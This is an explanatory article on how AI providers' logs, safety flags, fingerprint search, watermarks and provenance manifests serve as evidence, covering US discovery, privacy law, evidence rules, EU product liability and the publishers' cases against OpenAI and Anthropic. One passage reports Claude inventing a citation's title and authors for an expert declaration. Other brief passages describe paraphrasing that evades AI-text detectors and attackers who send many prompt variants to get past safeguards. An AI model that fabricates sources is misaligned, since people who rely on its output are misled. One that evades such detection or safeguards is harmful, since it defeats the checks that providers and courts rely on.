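# AI providers' own logs, watermarks and provenance records as evidence against them

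## What AI providers record about the content their systems make

When someone types a request into ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, the company behind the service (the provider) usually stores the request and the answer, and runs both through software that looks for misuse. Often the provider also hides a signal in the output or attaches a signed statement of origin to the file. Providers create these records to catch abusers, to repair and improve their products, and more recently to comply with European rules on marking AI content. But the records are also evidence. If a chatbot encouraged a suicide, or a model reprinted a newspaper's articles, the best account of what happened is often on the provider's servers.

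The provider is both the defendant and the holder of the evidence, and only the provider has the means to read several of these records.

Someone with a complaint against a provider usually needs its records to answer at least one of four questions: whether the company's system made the disputed content, what the company knew about it, whether its safeguards worked, and how often such cases occur. A single stored conversation may be enough to establish where a text came from but not how common such texts are, so it matters which records survive.

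### The stored conversation

When a user asks a chatbot to write an email chasing an unpaid debt and make an image of an invoice to go with it, the provider stores the request and the reply, along with metadata, in a generation log, which court papers call an output log. *Grounding AI Policy* (Nicholas, 2024) lists the metadata as timestamps, session identifiers, the system version, errors, refusals, policy violations, and user details such as device and location. Google also collects the model's "thinking steps" in Gemini. Even a full log doesn't show how the text was used. Nicholas gives the example of such an email, which could serve a phishing scam or smooth over an awkward debt between acquaintances, and the log would look the same in either case.

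How long a provider keeps a log depends on the product and the user's settings. The consumer rows below come from OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026). Business customers mostly use a model through an API, which lets their own software send it requests. The business rows come from OpenAI's developer documentation and Anthropic's *API and data retention*.

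| Service | Ordinary life of a conversation | What shortens it | What can outlast it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | Temporary chat: up to 30 days | De-identified chats; material OpenAI must keep for security or legal reasons |
| Claude, consumer plans | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | Deletion by the user | Flagged chats, up to 2 years |
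| Gemini | 18 months | A 3-month setting; temporary chat: 72 hours | Chats that human reviewers have read, up to 3 years |
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days in abuse-monitoring logs; longer for some features | Zero-retention contract | Images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material |
| Anthropic API | 30 days for the strongest models; otherwise not stored by default | Zero-retention contract, for other models | Flagged content, up to 2 years |

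Retention rules change often enough that a lawyer who wants logs from a given month would first have to find out which rule applied then. In June 2026, Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* still listed automatic deletion within 30 days as the API default.

De-identification removes details that could reveal who a user is. Google, for example, disconnects chats from the user's account before it passes them to outside reviewers. A researcher could still include such a chat in a count, but it is almost useless to a plaintiff who must show that a particular person received a particular answer on a particular day.

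Users and providers both help determine which conversations are deleted. In a copyright case brought by news publishers, OpenAI (2025) told a federal court in New York that users own their conversations and that the company had not itself decided to destroy any. Users who press delete do make a choice, and may have good private reasons for it. But the provider decides what choices they have. It sets the 30-day deletion period and decides which customers may have a contract under which it stores no prompts or responses.

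OpenAI and Anthropic have recently diverged on those zero-retention contracts. Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has required 30 days of data storage for its most capable models, whatever contract the customer had before. Its stated reason, in *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, is that some attacks only become visible across many requests, such as when an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will work. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's plan to serve its most advanced models to businesses without keeping their data.

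### Safety flags and account actions

The debt email also passes through automated checks. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists the company's methods: classifiers, reasoning models, lists of blocked terms, matching against known bad files, and reports from users. If a check flags a prompt, an upload or an output, OpenAI typically warns the user or blocks the reply, and it may stop the user from sharing the chat or, rarely, ban the account. Human reviewers look at some cases, and OpenAI notifies the police if the reviewers see an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. Each step can leave an entry, such as a score, a category, a reviewer's decision or a ban. Staff can read these entries, but the user sees at most the warning or the ban.

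Providers often keep flags longer than the flagged conversations. Anthropic keeps flagged consumer chats for up to two years but their safety scores for up to seven, so for as long as five years it may have a score showing that its software flagged a conversation but no longer have the conversation itself. Under a zero-retention contract, Anthropic also keeps the classifier results without the text, except where it needs the text to comply with the law or combat misuse.

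OpenAI has taken the separation further. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system called Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns of misuse across many interactions while the content stays on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's under keys that only the customer holds. When content is flagged, OpenAI receives only the category and severity of the alert. Hospitals and banks have good reason to want this, but it also means that a court asking what OpenAI knew would find only that category and severity in OpenAI's files, and would have to get the content from the customer.

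Selective retention also makes it harder to judge whether safeguards work. If a provider keeps flagged material for two years and lets the rest expire, the archive will come to consist mostly of material the classifier flagged. Harmful material it missed will survive only if a user kept the chat. An investigator looking a year later will therefore tend to overestimate how well the safeguards worked.

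### Searching for a known output

A provider that stores its outputs can search them. The crudest way is to compare hashes, which are short strings computed from files. The same file always produces the same hash, and changing even one bit produces a quite different one. Hashes therefore find only exact copies, and the search will miss an invoice that somebody has cropped or an email that somebody has reworded.

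Fingerprint search is meant to find altered copies. The provider stores a compact numerical description of each output, computed so that similar items get similar descriptions. To check a suspect file, it computes the file's description and searches for similar ones among those it has stored. Someone has to choose how similar two descriptions must be to count as a match. A loose threshold will return false matches, and a strict one will miss edited copies.

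In the 2023 paper *Paraphrasing Evades Detectors of AI-Generated Text, but Retrieval Is an Effective Defense*, Kalpesh Krishna and colleagues proposed that AI providers store the text their systems generate and search all of it for matches in meaning to a suspect text. They had trained a model to reword AI-written text, and the results got past the detectors of the day, including watermark detectors. With 15 million stored outputs, the search caught between 80% and 97% of the reworded texts and wrongly matched about 1% of human-written ones. In their design the provider has to maintain the store, so nobody else can run the search without its help.

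A match can be stronger evidence than a watermark, because it may lead back to a log entry with a time, an account and a prompt. A failure to match is much weaker evidence, because the system may never have made the item, the entry may have expired, or the customer may have had a zero-retention contract under which no entry was kept.

When OpenAI launched the Sora video app on September 30, 2025, it said in *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) that it maintained internal reverse-image and audio search tools that could "trace videos back to Sora with high accuracy", and that these built on systems it already used for ChatGPT images and the first Sora. It did not quantify "high accuracy" or open the tools to outsiders. The system card for Sora 2, which describes the model's risks and protections, is more cautious, saying that internal tools "help assess" whether a video or audio clip came from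 OpenAI's products. OpenAI used the stronger wording again in March 2026, in *Creating with Sora safely* (2026).

OpenAI closed the Sora app on April 26, 2026 and the Sora API on September 24. In *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, OpenAI promised to permanently delete any data associated with a person's use of Sora, after a final export period if it could offer one. Its documented policy for the API had been to let users download a video for 48 hours, then store it for 30 days for abuse monitoring. If OpenAI followed that policy, the last API videos left its monitoring store around the end of October.

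OpenAI's shutdown notice did not mention the search tools. A fingerprint need not contain the video it describes, so OpenAI could delete every video and keep the index, but it is unclear whether it has done so. This matters to anyone who finds a damaging Sora clip today, because OpenAI's public checking page accepts images, audio and PDFs, but not video. The clip may still carry a visible watermark or a signed manifest. If an uploader has removed both, the obvious remaining option is to ask OpenAI to search, if it still can.

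### Marks that travel with the file

The last two records, watermarks and manifests, leave the provider's systems with the content. A watermark is a hidden statistical signal that the provider adds to the output while generating it. OpenAI puts SynthID, a watermark from Google DeepMind, into images and audio, and since October 2026 it has marked ChatGPT's text in the EU with its own method, textGrain. A manifest is a signed statement attached to the file, in a format maintained by the industry group C2PA. It can record which tool made the file and when. The invoice image would therefore normally carry both a watermark and a manifest, and the email would carry at most a watermark.

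Deleting the chat doesn't remove the manifest or watermark from copies already in circulation, and no retention period applies to either. But a screenshot is enough to remove a manifest, and heavy editing or translation can destroy a watermark. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) gives these weaknesses as the company's reason for using both on images.

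Who can check a mark depends on the kind of key used to make it. A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a private key can produce for a given file, and it stops matching if anyone alters the file. In public-key checking, the signer publishes a second key that anyone can use to test a signature but not to make one. In secret-key checking, the same secret creates the mark and tests for it, so anyone able to run the test independently could probably also forge the mark. Manifests use public keys. NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, observed in *AI Output Disclosures* (2024) that watermarks have generally relied on secrecy, and it doubted that such secrecy could survive in open-source systems.

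A provider can reduce this problem by offering the test as a service, as OpenAI does for images and audio, though users have to trust the result. Access is more limited for text. OpenAI considers applications from research, academic and similar institutions that study provenance or detection, and treats other uses as outside the programme, so a plaintiff's lawyer may not qualify.

### Matching the records to the questions

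| Record | Did its system make this? | What did the company know? | Did its safeguards work? | How often does this happen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation log | Yes, while it lasts | Only what the company held, not what anyone read | Yes, read alongside the flags | Yes, given the full set or a fair sample |
| Safety flags and account actions | Indirectly | The best evidence there is | Shows catches; misses need the log | Detected cases only |
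| Fingerprint search | Yes, if the provider kept the output or its fingerprint | No | Not by itself | Only for outputs similar to a known one |
| Watermark | Shows that the system processed it | No | One failure, if the output broke the provider's rules | Only across files that outsiders can collect |
| Signed manifest | Yes, if intact, often with tool and time | No | As for a watermark | As for a watermark |

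"Processed" in the watermark row covers both generating content and editing something a user uploaded. OpenAI cautions that a detected signal does not show which of the two its tools did, so a genuine photograph retouched in ChatGPT could carry the watermark. OpenAI's signals also contain no information about the user or the prompt.

Frequency is the hardest of the four questions for an outsider to answer. Nicholas complained in 2024 that AI companies let researchers probe their products for possible harms but gave them no information on how people actually used those products, so outsiders could not tell common harms from merely conceivable ones. Providers do publish some totals. Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, but that total measures enforcement and does not show how many violations went unnoticed. An outsider could only estimate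 that number from a sample of the unflagged logs.

The provider does not have sole control of these records. Users can keep copies of their own chats, and when customers reach Anthropic's strongest models through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, the retained data stays with Amazon or Google. But a user's copy does not include the provider's internal scores or a reviewer's notes, which are central to a case about the provider's knowledge or safeguards. Anthropic records each time a reviewer opens a retained conversation from its strongest models, in a log that it calls tamper-proof and that reviewers cannot suppress or modify. The log protects against a rogue reviewer but offers less assurance about Anthropic itself, because Anthropic runs it.

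## How provider records are obtained and admitted in court

Anyone who wants to use a provider's records as evidence must first obtain them, in the US usually through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant material. A judge must then admit them at trial. Most disputes so far have been over obtaining the records.

### When the provider is a party

In a federal lawsuit against a provider, Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets either party request documents and data in the other's possession, custody or control. The plaintiff might ask for every conversation on a named account and every safety flag attached to them. The provider normally has 30 days to respond, and it must give specific reasons for any objection and disclose whether it is withholding anything. "Control" covers records that a company has a right to get from someone else. This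 could matter when customers use Claude through Amazon or Google, because the cloud company keeps the retained data. If a judge decided that Anthropic did not control that data, the plaintiff would have to subpoena Amazon or Google.

Rule 26 limits the plaintiff to material that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case. The judge weighs the burden of producing the material against factors such as the amount at stake and each side's access to the information. The access factor usually favours the plaintiff, because only the provider has the logs. The provider may object that the request is too broad, intrudes on users' privacy or would expose trade secrets. Judges tend to handle privacy and secrecy with a protective order, which restricts who may see the material, and then let discovery go ahead. A provider's defence can also widen what counts as relevant.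 In January 2026, a federal judge in New York upheld an order for 20 million de-identified ChatGPT logs, accepting that logs containing none of the plaintiffs' work could still bear on OpenAI's fair-use defence, as Data Privacy and Security Insider reported.

Plaintiffs may also need someone to explain the logs. For example, a plaintiff may have a severity score without knowing who saw it or what it was supposed to trigger. Under Rule 30(b)(6), the plaintiff can list topics for a deposition, and the provider must then choose a representative and prepare that person to testify to whatever the provider knows or could reasonably find out about them. The representative can't refuse to answer a question because another team handles the matter. The provider can object that the topics are vague or that they seek its lawyers' confidential work.

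### The sample in Concord v. Anthropic

Concord Music Group and other music publishers sued Anthropic in October 2023, alleging that it had trained Claude on the lyrics of about 500 songs and that Claude reproduced them. Discovery centred on six months of Claude conversations, from September 2023 to March 2024. The two sides eventually agreed that Claude's typical uses could be relevant, but searching the whole collection for them was slow and technically difficult. Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California therefore required a statistically significant sample in her *Order Resolving Discovery Disputes* (2025), and barred Anthropic from later arguing that the sample misrepresented the whole. Without that condition, a provider could hand over a sample and then dispute the plaintiff's conclusions by claiming the sample was unrepresentative.

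The judge also had to decide how Anthropic would search for the songs. For songs with distinctive titles, the publishers wanted every record that contained both the title and the word "lyrics". Anthropic wanted only records where the two appeared within five words of each other. The judge set the limit at twenty words.

The parties then argued about the size of the sample. Both assumed that about 0.006% of the records, or 6 in every 100,000, would be relevant, and both wanted 95% confidence. In Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Joint Discovery Submission Regarding Dispute as to Sampling Protocol* (2025), the publishers proposed a sample of 24.5 million records and Anthropic proposed 1 million. The proposals differed because the two sides would tolerate different amounts of error. For rare events, the relative margin of error is roughly 1.96/√k, where k is the expected number of relevant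 records in the sample.

| Sample | Relevant records expected | Relative margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million (Anthropic) | 60 | about 25% |
| 5 million (the judge's order) | 300 | about 11% |
| 24.5 million (publishers) | 1,470 | about 5% |

The publishers argued that a small sample would miss rare but important events, such as Anthropic's founder using Claude to look for their lyrics. Anthropic replied that the publishers had alleged massive infringement but were now treating lyric requests as extremely rare.

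In the court's *Order on Joint Discovery Submissions* (2025), Judge van Keulen settled on 5 million pairs of prompts and outputs after questioning both sides' experts. Anthropic's lawyers had used Claude to format their expert's citations, and Claude had invented a title and authors for one of the articles. The judge struck the paragraph with that citation and counted the error against the credibility of the expert's whole declaration.

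She ordered that half of the sample come from the four weeks before the lawsuit and half from the five months after it. Unless the two periods had the same amount of traffic, anyone who wants a rate for the whole six months will have to weight the two halves.

In Concord, Anthropic proposed a sample of 1 million pairs in April 2025, and Judge van Keulen ordered 5 million in May. OpenAI (2025), resisting a similar demand in New York, told the court that Anthropic had "affirmatively offered" the 5 million pairs. Judging by the filings, that number is wrong, but OpenAI had a point about the method, because Anthropic itself had proposed a random sample with no filter for relevance. Van Keulen therefore never had to decide whether she could force such a sample on an unwilling provider. This makes Concord a good precedent on how large a sample should be, but a weaker one on whether a provider must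 hand over irrelevant chats.

The sample also included prompts from the publishers' investigators, who had been testing Claude by asking it for lyrics. Unless those prompts were separated out, the plaintiffs' attempts to provoke a failure would count as ordinary use. The judge treated the prompts as attorney work product, meaning material prepared for a lawsuit that the other side normally cannot demand, and refused Anthropic a Rule 30(b)(6) deposition about them. But because the publishers meant to rely on the occasions when Claude's guardrails had failed, she ordered them in October 2025 to disclose how many of their own prompts were in the sample, how many had produced lyrics and how many had not. Anthropic called this the denominator. Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Joint Discovery Dispute Statement Regarding the Court’s October 12, 2025 Order* (2025) describes a further dispute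 over whether the publishers had to provide the same figures for some 15,000 records that Anthropic had found by keyword.

### When the provider is not a party

Often the plaintiff is suing someone other than the AI provider, such as an ex-partner who made fake images or a clinic that put a chatbot on its website. The plaintiff's lawyer can then subpoena the provider under Rule 45 or the equivalent state rule. Rule 45 gives the provider, as a non-party, more protection than Rule 34 would give it as a party. The provider generally has 14 days to object, and a judge must cancel or narrow a subpoena that imposes an undue burden or demands privileged material.

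Users may also object to subpoenas for their chats. The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (2026) describes a New York state case in which Justice Rhonda Fischer quashed such a subpoena because the user had been doing legal research for the lawsuit, which made the chats work product.

A provider that receives a civil subpoena for chats may also rely on the Stored Communications Act, which Congress passed in 1986 with email and rented computer processing in mind. The Act forbids companies that offer such services to the public from knowingly disclosing the contents of their customers' communications, and its exceptions don't include civil subpoenas. A user can sue a company that discloses contents wrongly, so a cautious company has good reason to refuse. According to course slides from Stanford, however, the company has a defence if it relied in good faith on a court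 order. The Act does allow a provider to give a private litigant records other than contents, such as account names and login times.

The prohibition is usually avoided by getting the user's consent, which allows the provider to disclose a conversation. If the user is a party to the case, a judge can order that person to download the chats and hand them over. In *Ajemian v. Yahoo* (2017), a case about a dead man's email, the highest court in Massachusetts held that the personal representatives of his estate could consent for him. Even with consent, the Act only permits disclosure, so the family may still need a court order to compel it.

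A victim's relatives are in a worse position to obtain chat logs than a user's relatives. Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft, Sam Altman sued for wrongful death in murder-suicide case* (2025) reports a claim that ChatGPT fed the delusions of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself. Her estate sued and alleged that OpenAI was refusing to give it the full chat logs. But the conversations were her son's, so on the reasoning in *Ajemian*, his estate's representative would have to consent to their disclosure.

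A provider that is itself being sued can still invoke the Act to protect other users, as Anthropic did in Concord when the publishers asked for the usernames and email addresses behind the chats. Van Keulen balanced the publishers' needs against users' privacy without ruling on that argument. Anthropic had to identify its own employees and agents but could replace other users' names with pseudonyms, as long as it kept a key so that it could identify a particular user if the publishers later showed a need.

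### Does the Act cover chatbots?

Courts have not settled whether the Act covers a user's prompts and a model's replies. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argues that it covers both, by the same logic courts have applied to web traffic for more than twenty years. They have treated traffic between a browser and a website as electronic communications, although only a computer is at the other end, and search queries as the contents of communications. Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* warns only that the Act may prohibit AI companies from answering civil subpoenas.

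The opposing argument starts from the Act's wording. The Act allows disclosure with the consent of an "intended recipient", and a company that runs a chatbot looks much like the recipient of a prompt. The Act also protects remotely processed content only if the company has no authority to look at it for purposes beyond storage and processing, but several chatbot companies reserve the right to train on consumers' chats. In 2024 a California appeals court used similar reasoning to hold that Snap and Meta fell outside the Act, and the state's Supreme Court agreed to review the decision.

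The broad reading of the Act benefits a provider whenever an outsider asks for chats. It also benefits users, whose interest is serious. But the Act does not stop a provider's own staff from reading stored chats, so the company could study every conversation relevant to a dispute while telling the other side that the law forbids it to share them.

### Warrants and regulators' demands

The police can get contents with a warrant, which requires a judge to find probable cause. The Act would let the government get some stored messages with orders that require less than probable cause. But in *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court held that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in email stored with a provider, and that the Act is unconstitutional to the extent that it lets the government obtain such email without a warrant. Best Lawyers treats *Warshak* as the best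 authority for protecting chat logs as well, though Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* describes the constitutional question as open.

OpenAI's policy is to disclose content only in response to a warrant or its equivalent. xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, refers more loosely to a subpoena, court order or warrant. A provider can object that a warrant is too broad. Pfefferkorn worries most about "reverse" warrants, in which investigators know the prompt and want the company to find the user. Homeland Security agents have already served OpenAI with one aimed at a single account, and she infers that the company could as easily return a list of everyone who typed a given prompt. OpenAI's disclosures are still few. According to TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026), the company disclosed data from just over 80 accounts in the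 second half of 2025, more than four times the figure a year earlier.

Police mostly want chats as evidence against users, while regulators are more likely to investigate the company. State attorneys general can demand documents under consumer-protection laws before suing, and companies have tried to resist these demands too under the Stored Communications Act. *Meta Platforms v. DC* (Deahl, 2023) concerned a District of Columbia subpoena for records of how Facebook had enforced its rules on COVID-19 vaccine misinformation. Meta argued that the Act required a warrant. The District's highest court enforced the subpoena, but the posts in question were public, so an AI provider would have a better argument against a demand for private chats. Its argument would be much weaker against a demand for internal risk reports or counts of flagged accounts, because those are the company's own records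 rather than customers' communications.

The Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer-protection agency, can issue similar demands when it investigates a possible violation. Section 6(b) of its founding statute also lets it order companies to file special reports without suspecting them of a violation, as it did in September 2025 with seven companies that offer companion chatbots, including OpenAI and Meta. A recipient can ask the Commission to narrow or cancel an order, and if it still refuses to comply, the agency has to go to court to enforce the order. These orders are well suited to finding out how often something happens, because the agency can require a company to calculate a figure, whereas Rule 34 covers only records that already exist. However, the Commission keeps much of what it receives confidential, so a private plaintiff may never see the company's answer.

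### The European Union's disclosure rule

Many European countries have nothing like American discovery. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, gives injured people a narrower version of it. The directive makes manufacturers liable for defective products, including software, without proof of fault. It applies to products placed on the market after December 8, 2026 (changed from December 9 by a correction in May 2026).

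Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order disclosure of relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal". The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and must consider trade secrets and the interests of third parties, presumably including other users. It can also require a party to present the evidence in an understandable form. A provider might then have to explain its flag codes as well as export them.

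If the defendant fails to disclose evidence it is required to disclose, Article 10(2)(a) requires the court to presume that the product was defective. The claimant must still prove the damage and may also have to prove causation, although Article 10(3) presumes causation when the damage is of a kind typical of the defect. Under Article 10(4), a claimant can also benefit from a presumption of defect, causation or both by showing that what is to be presumed is likely, but excessively difficult to prove because of technical complexity. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions under Article 10(5).

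This is a strong incentive to produce logs, but it has gaps. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property or loss of non-professional data, so a news publisher with a copyright complaint cannot use it. Article 9 also covers only what the defendant has. If a chat was deleted under an ordinary 30-day policy before anyone complained, the provider could argue that it had not failed to disclose anything, and the claimant would have to rely on Article 10(4) instead. A user without a copy of the chat may also struggle to make the claim plausible. The start date is also hard to apply to services that change every few weeks, since courts will have to decide when a much-updated chatbot was placed on the market.

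The directive also depends on national legislation, which was due by December 9, 2026. Around August, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three member states that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no visible progress. Some states were writing new disclosure provisions, while others were relying wholly or partly on their existing procedure. *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) announced in October that the German parliament had passed its law, and Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, wrote that the new rules would cover apps and AI systems from December 9. Austria is late. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, noted on December 4 that the government had still not put a bill before parliament. A directive does not by itself create obligations for private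 companies, so until Austria legislates, a claimant there will have to rely on the old law, which judges must read in line with the directive as far as they can.

A separate proposed directive on AI liability would have gone further, with its own disclosure rules for high-risk systems, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in October 2026 members of the European Parliament were split over reviving the idea.

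### Getting a record admitted

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how much of a medicine is safe to take, and the chatbot names a dangerous dose. A classifier scores the chat as high risk, but a human reviewer opens it and types "no action needed". The user takes the dose, survives and sues, and the provider hands over the log. To be admitted in a US federal court, the log must satisfy the Federal Rules of Evidence.

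The plaintiff must first authenticate the log, which under Rule 901 means offering enough evidence for a jury to find that it is what the plaintiff claims. This is easy because the company took the log from its own servers and would struggle to argue that it is fake. A screenshot from the user's phone would be easier to challenge.

A provider that wants to use the log can call an employee to describe the logging system and show that it gives accurate results, as Rule 901(b)(9) allows. Instead of calling a witness, it can submit a qualified person's written certificate, under Rule 902(13) for records that an electronic process generated or Rule 902(14) for copied data, typically when the copy's hash matches the original's. A certificate establishes only that the record is authentic, so the record may still be wrong or inadmissible for another reason. Scholars have criticised Rule 901(b)(9)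 for conflating authenticity with reliability, but according to *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an October 2025 memo to the federal rules committee warned that abolishing the rule could make simple machine records harder to authenticate.

The hearsay rule excludes an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it asserts is true, because the other side can't cross-examine whoever made it. There are many exceptions. The most important here is Rule 801(d)(2), under which a party's own statements are not hearsay when its opponent offers them. That includes what employees say or write about matters within their jobs. The concern about cross-examination doesn't apply, because a company doesn't need to cross-examine itself. The hearsay rule therefore applies differently to the parts of a log depending on who offers them.

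| Part of the log | Offered against the provider | Offered by the provider |
|---|---|---|
| User's prompt | Admissible to show what the system received | Admissible against a user who is suing, as that user's own statement; less certain against heirs |
| Chatbot's reply | Admissible to show what the user read | The same |
| Timestamp or classifier score | Generally not hearsay, because no person made the statement | Generally not hearsay, but the provider must show that the system works |
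| Reviewer's note | Admissible as the company's own statement | Hearsay, unless it qualifies as a business record |
| Report written after a complaint | Admissible as the company's own statement, unless privileged | Hearsay, and probably too self-serving to qualify as a business record |

A provider usually gets its own records admitted under the business-records exception, Rule 803(6). Someone with knowledge must have made the record, or supplied the information for it, at or near the time of the event. The company must also have kept the record in the course of regular business and made such records as a regular practice. The judge can still exclude it if the opponent shows that the source or the circumstances make it untrustworthy. A reviewer's routine note would often qualify, but an account the safety team wrote after hearing from lawyers probably would not. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943),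 the Supreme Court refused to let a railway use a crash account by its driver, who had since died, as a business record, because such reports are mainly for use in litigation rather than for running the railway.

So hearsay is a real obstacle for the provider, though a modest one for records it makes automatically. It will probably have more trouble defending how its records were selected. In the medicine case, the provider might offer 200 other chats in which its chatbot refused to name a dose. The plaintiff would ask how many chats it had searched to find them, and whether it had kept the ones that went badly. If its retention rules kept flagged chats longest, the archive would already over-represent the safeguards' successes. Rule 106 lets an opponent introduce other parts of a record that fairness requires the jury to consider alongside it, and Rule 1006 requires a party that proves a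 point with a summary to make the underlying records available. A plaintiff who claims that bad conversations are common has the same selection problem, unlike one who offers a single conversation to prove that it happened. In Concord, the judge made the publishers disclose how many of their own prompts in the sample had failed to produce lyrics.

Either side usually needs an expert to support a claim about frequency. Rule 702 requires the party offering the expert to show that the testimony more likely than not rests on sufficient facts, uses reliable methods and applies them reliably to the case. This standard applies both to a statistician who extrapolates from a sample of logs and to an engineer who testifies that a watermark detector's score means a provider's model made an image.

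### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 governs witnesses, which leaves a possible loophole for software. A party could offer a program's conclusion without an expert, using a certificate under Rule 902(13) or the testimony of an employee who ran the program but does not know how it works. The federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules drafted Rule 707 to close this loophole. The first version, reproduced in UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*, would apply the Rule 702 tests to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert if the same conclusion from a human witness would count as expert testimony. The committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish it, with the Department of Justice dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Public comment ran from August 2025 to February 2026.

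Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 is not in force, and it moved back a stage on May 7, 2026, when the committee declined to send it forward. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, explains that most commentators found "machine-generated" too broad, while others disputed whether the problem was pressing and whether AI evidence should ever be admitted without an expert. The American Bar Association called the rule redundant, and LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the committee planned a small conference on it for the autumn of 2026. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for at least three years.

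The committee's redraft is narrower and stricter. It covers only "artificial intelligence", which it defines as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. The party offering the output would have to give notice and would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. A judge could accept other proof only in exceptional circumstances.

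Neither draft would have much effect on whether the chatbot's reply is admitted in the medicine case, because the plaintiff offers it to show what the user read, not to prove that it was true. The drafts would matter more for the classifier's score if the provider uses it to prove that a chat was harmless, since an expert might otherwise make that judgment. A watermark detector's result raises the same issue, although lawyers could dispute whether a fixed statistical test is "artificial intelligence" under the new definition. For now, a provider could try to put either result before a jury with a certificate from its own engineer, and the plaintiff would have to persuade the judge that existing rules require more.

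## The ChatGPT logs in the news publishers' copyright case

The New York Times sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft on December 27, 2023, alleging that they had copied millions of its articles to train AI models and that ChatGPT repeated some of them to users. Several other publishers sued, including the Daily News, the Center for Investigative Reporting, The Intercept and Ziff Davis, which owns CNET and Mashable. A federal court in New York is now handling the cases together, with Judge Sidney Stein presiding and Magistrate Judge Ona Wang managing discovery.

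The publishers can use OpenAI's training data to show what it copied, but they need its output logs to show how often ChatGPT passed their articles on to real users. Since January 2025 the publishers and OpenAI have argued about which logs OpenAI had to keep, how many it had to hand over, and whether those it handed over were a fair sample.

### The preservation order

A company facing a lawsuit must keep material that is likely to be evidence, even if it would normally delete it. Losing or destroying such material is called spoliation. In January 2025 the publishers complained that OpenAI was still deleting ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI answered that it was keeping many billions of others and had no existing way to save only those that referred to the publishers' articles. Judge Wang declined to make OpenAI keep everything, but she asked whether it could at least set aside or anonymise the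 chats that users had asked it to delete, and if not, why not.

By May she still had no clear answer. In an *Order* (Wang, 2025) dated May 13, she directed OpenAI to "preserve and segregate" all output logs that it would otherwise delete from then on, even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it. OpenAI asked her to reconsider, arguing that it had kept tens of billions of conversations and that the small number it had destroyed could not help the publishers' case.

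That argument works only if deleted chats resemble the ones that survive. Three days later, in a second *Order* (Wang, 2025), Wang refused to change her mind and repeated a hypothetical she had put to OpenAI in January, in which someone finds a way to read Times articles through ChatGPT without paying, hears about the lawsuit, and asks OpenAI to delete all the evidence. OpenAI (2025) took its objection to Stein on June 3, and he rejected it on June 26. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he called it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

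Neither judge claimed to know how many such users there were. People also delete chats about their health, marriages and jobs, and if most deleted chats are of that kind, they could be less relevant than the rest. Wang encouraged the parties to find a way to test whether the deleted chats differed from the others, and later ordered a sampling exercise to find out. The result is redacted in the public version of the publishers' court papers.

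The duty to save new chats ended on September 26, 2025, under terms the two sides negotiated and Wang approved in October. OpenAI still had to keep the chats it had already set aside. In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, OpenAI describes the change as restoring users' control over their private conversations and stresses that these users had nothing to do with the lawsuit.

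### From 1.4 billion logs to 20 million

According to OpenAI, the Times first demanded 1.4 billion conversations, in May 2025. The publishers then asked for 120 million, from December 2022 to November 2024, roughly ChatGPT's first two years, and OpenAI proposed 20 million. Vincent Monaco, an OpenAI employee and its main witness on the logs, said in a sworn declaration that OpenAI would have to retrieve each record from offline storage, decompress it, process it and de-identify it. He expected de-identifying 20 million records to take three to four weeks, with one engineer spending a fifth of their time on it.

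The smaller sample of 20 million logs was statistically defensible. If one log in 10,000 were relevant, it would contain about 2,000 relevant logs, with a margin of error of about 4.4% on that count. A sample of 120 million would reduce the margin to about 1.8% but take six times the work. The larger sample is easier to justify for much rarer events, such as a chat that reproduces an article word for word. The publishers accepted 20 million as a first step and reserved the right to ask for more.

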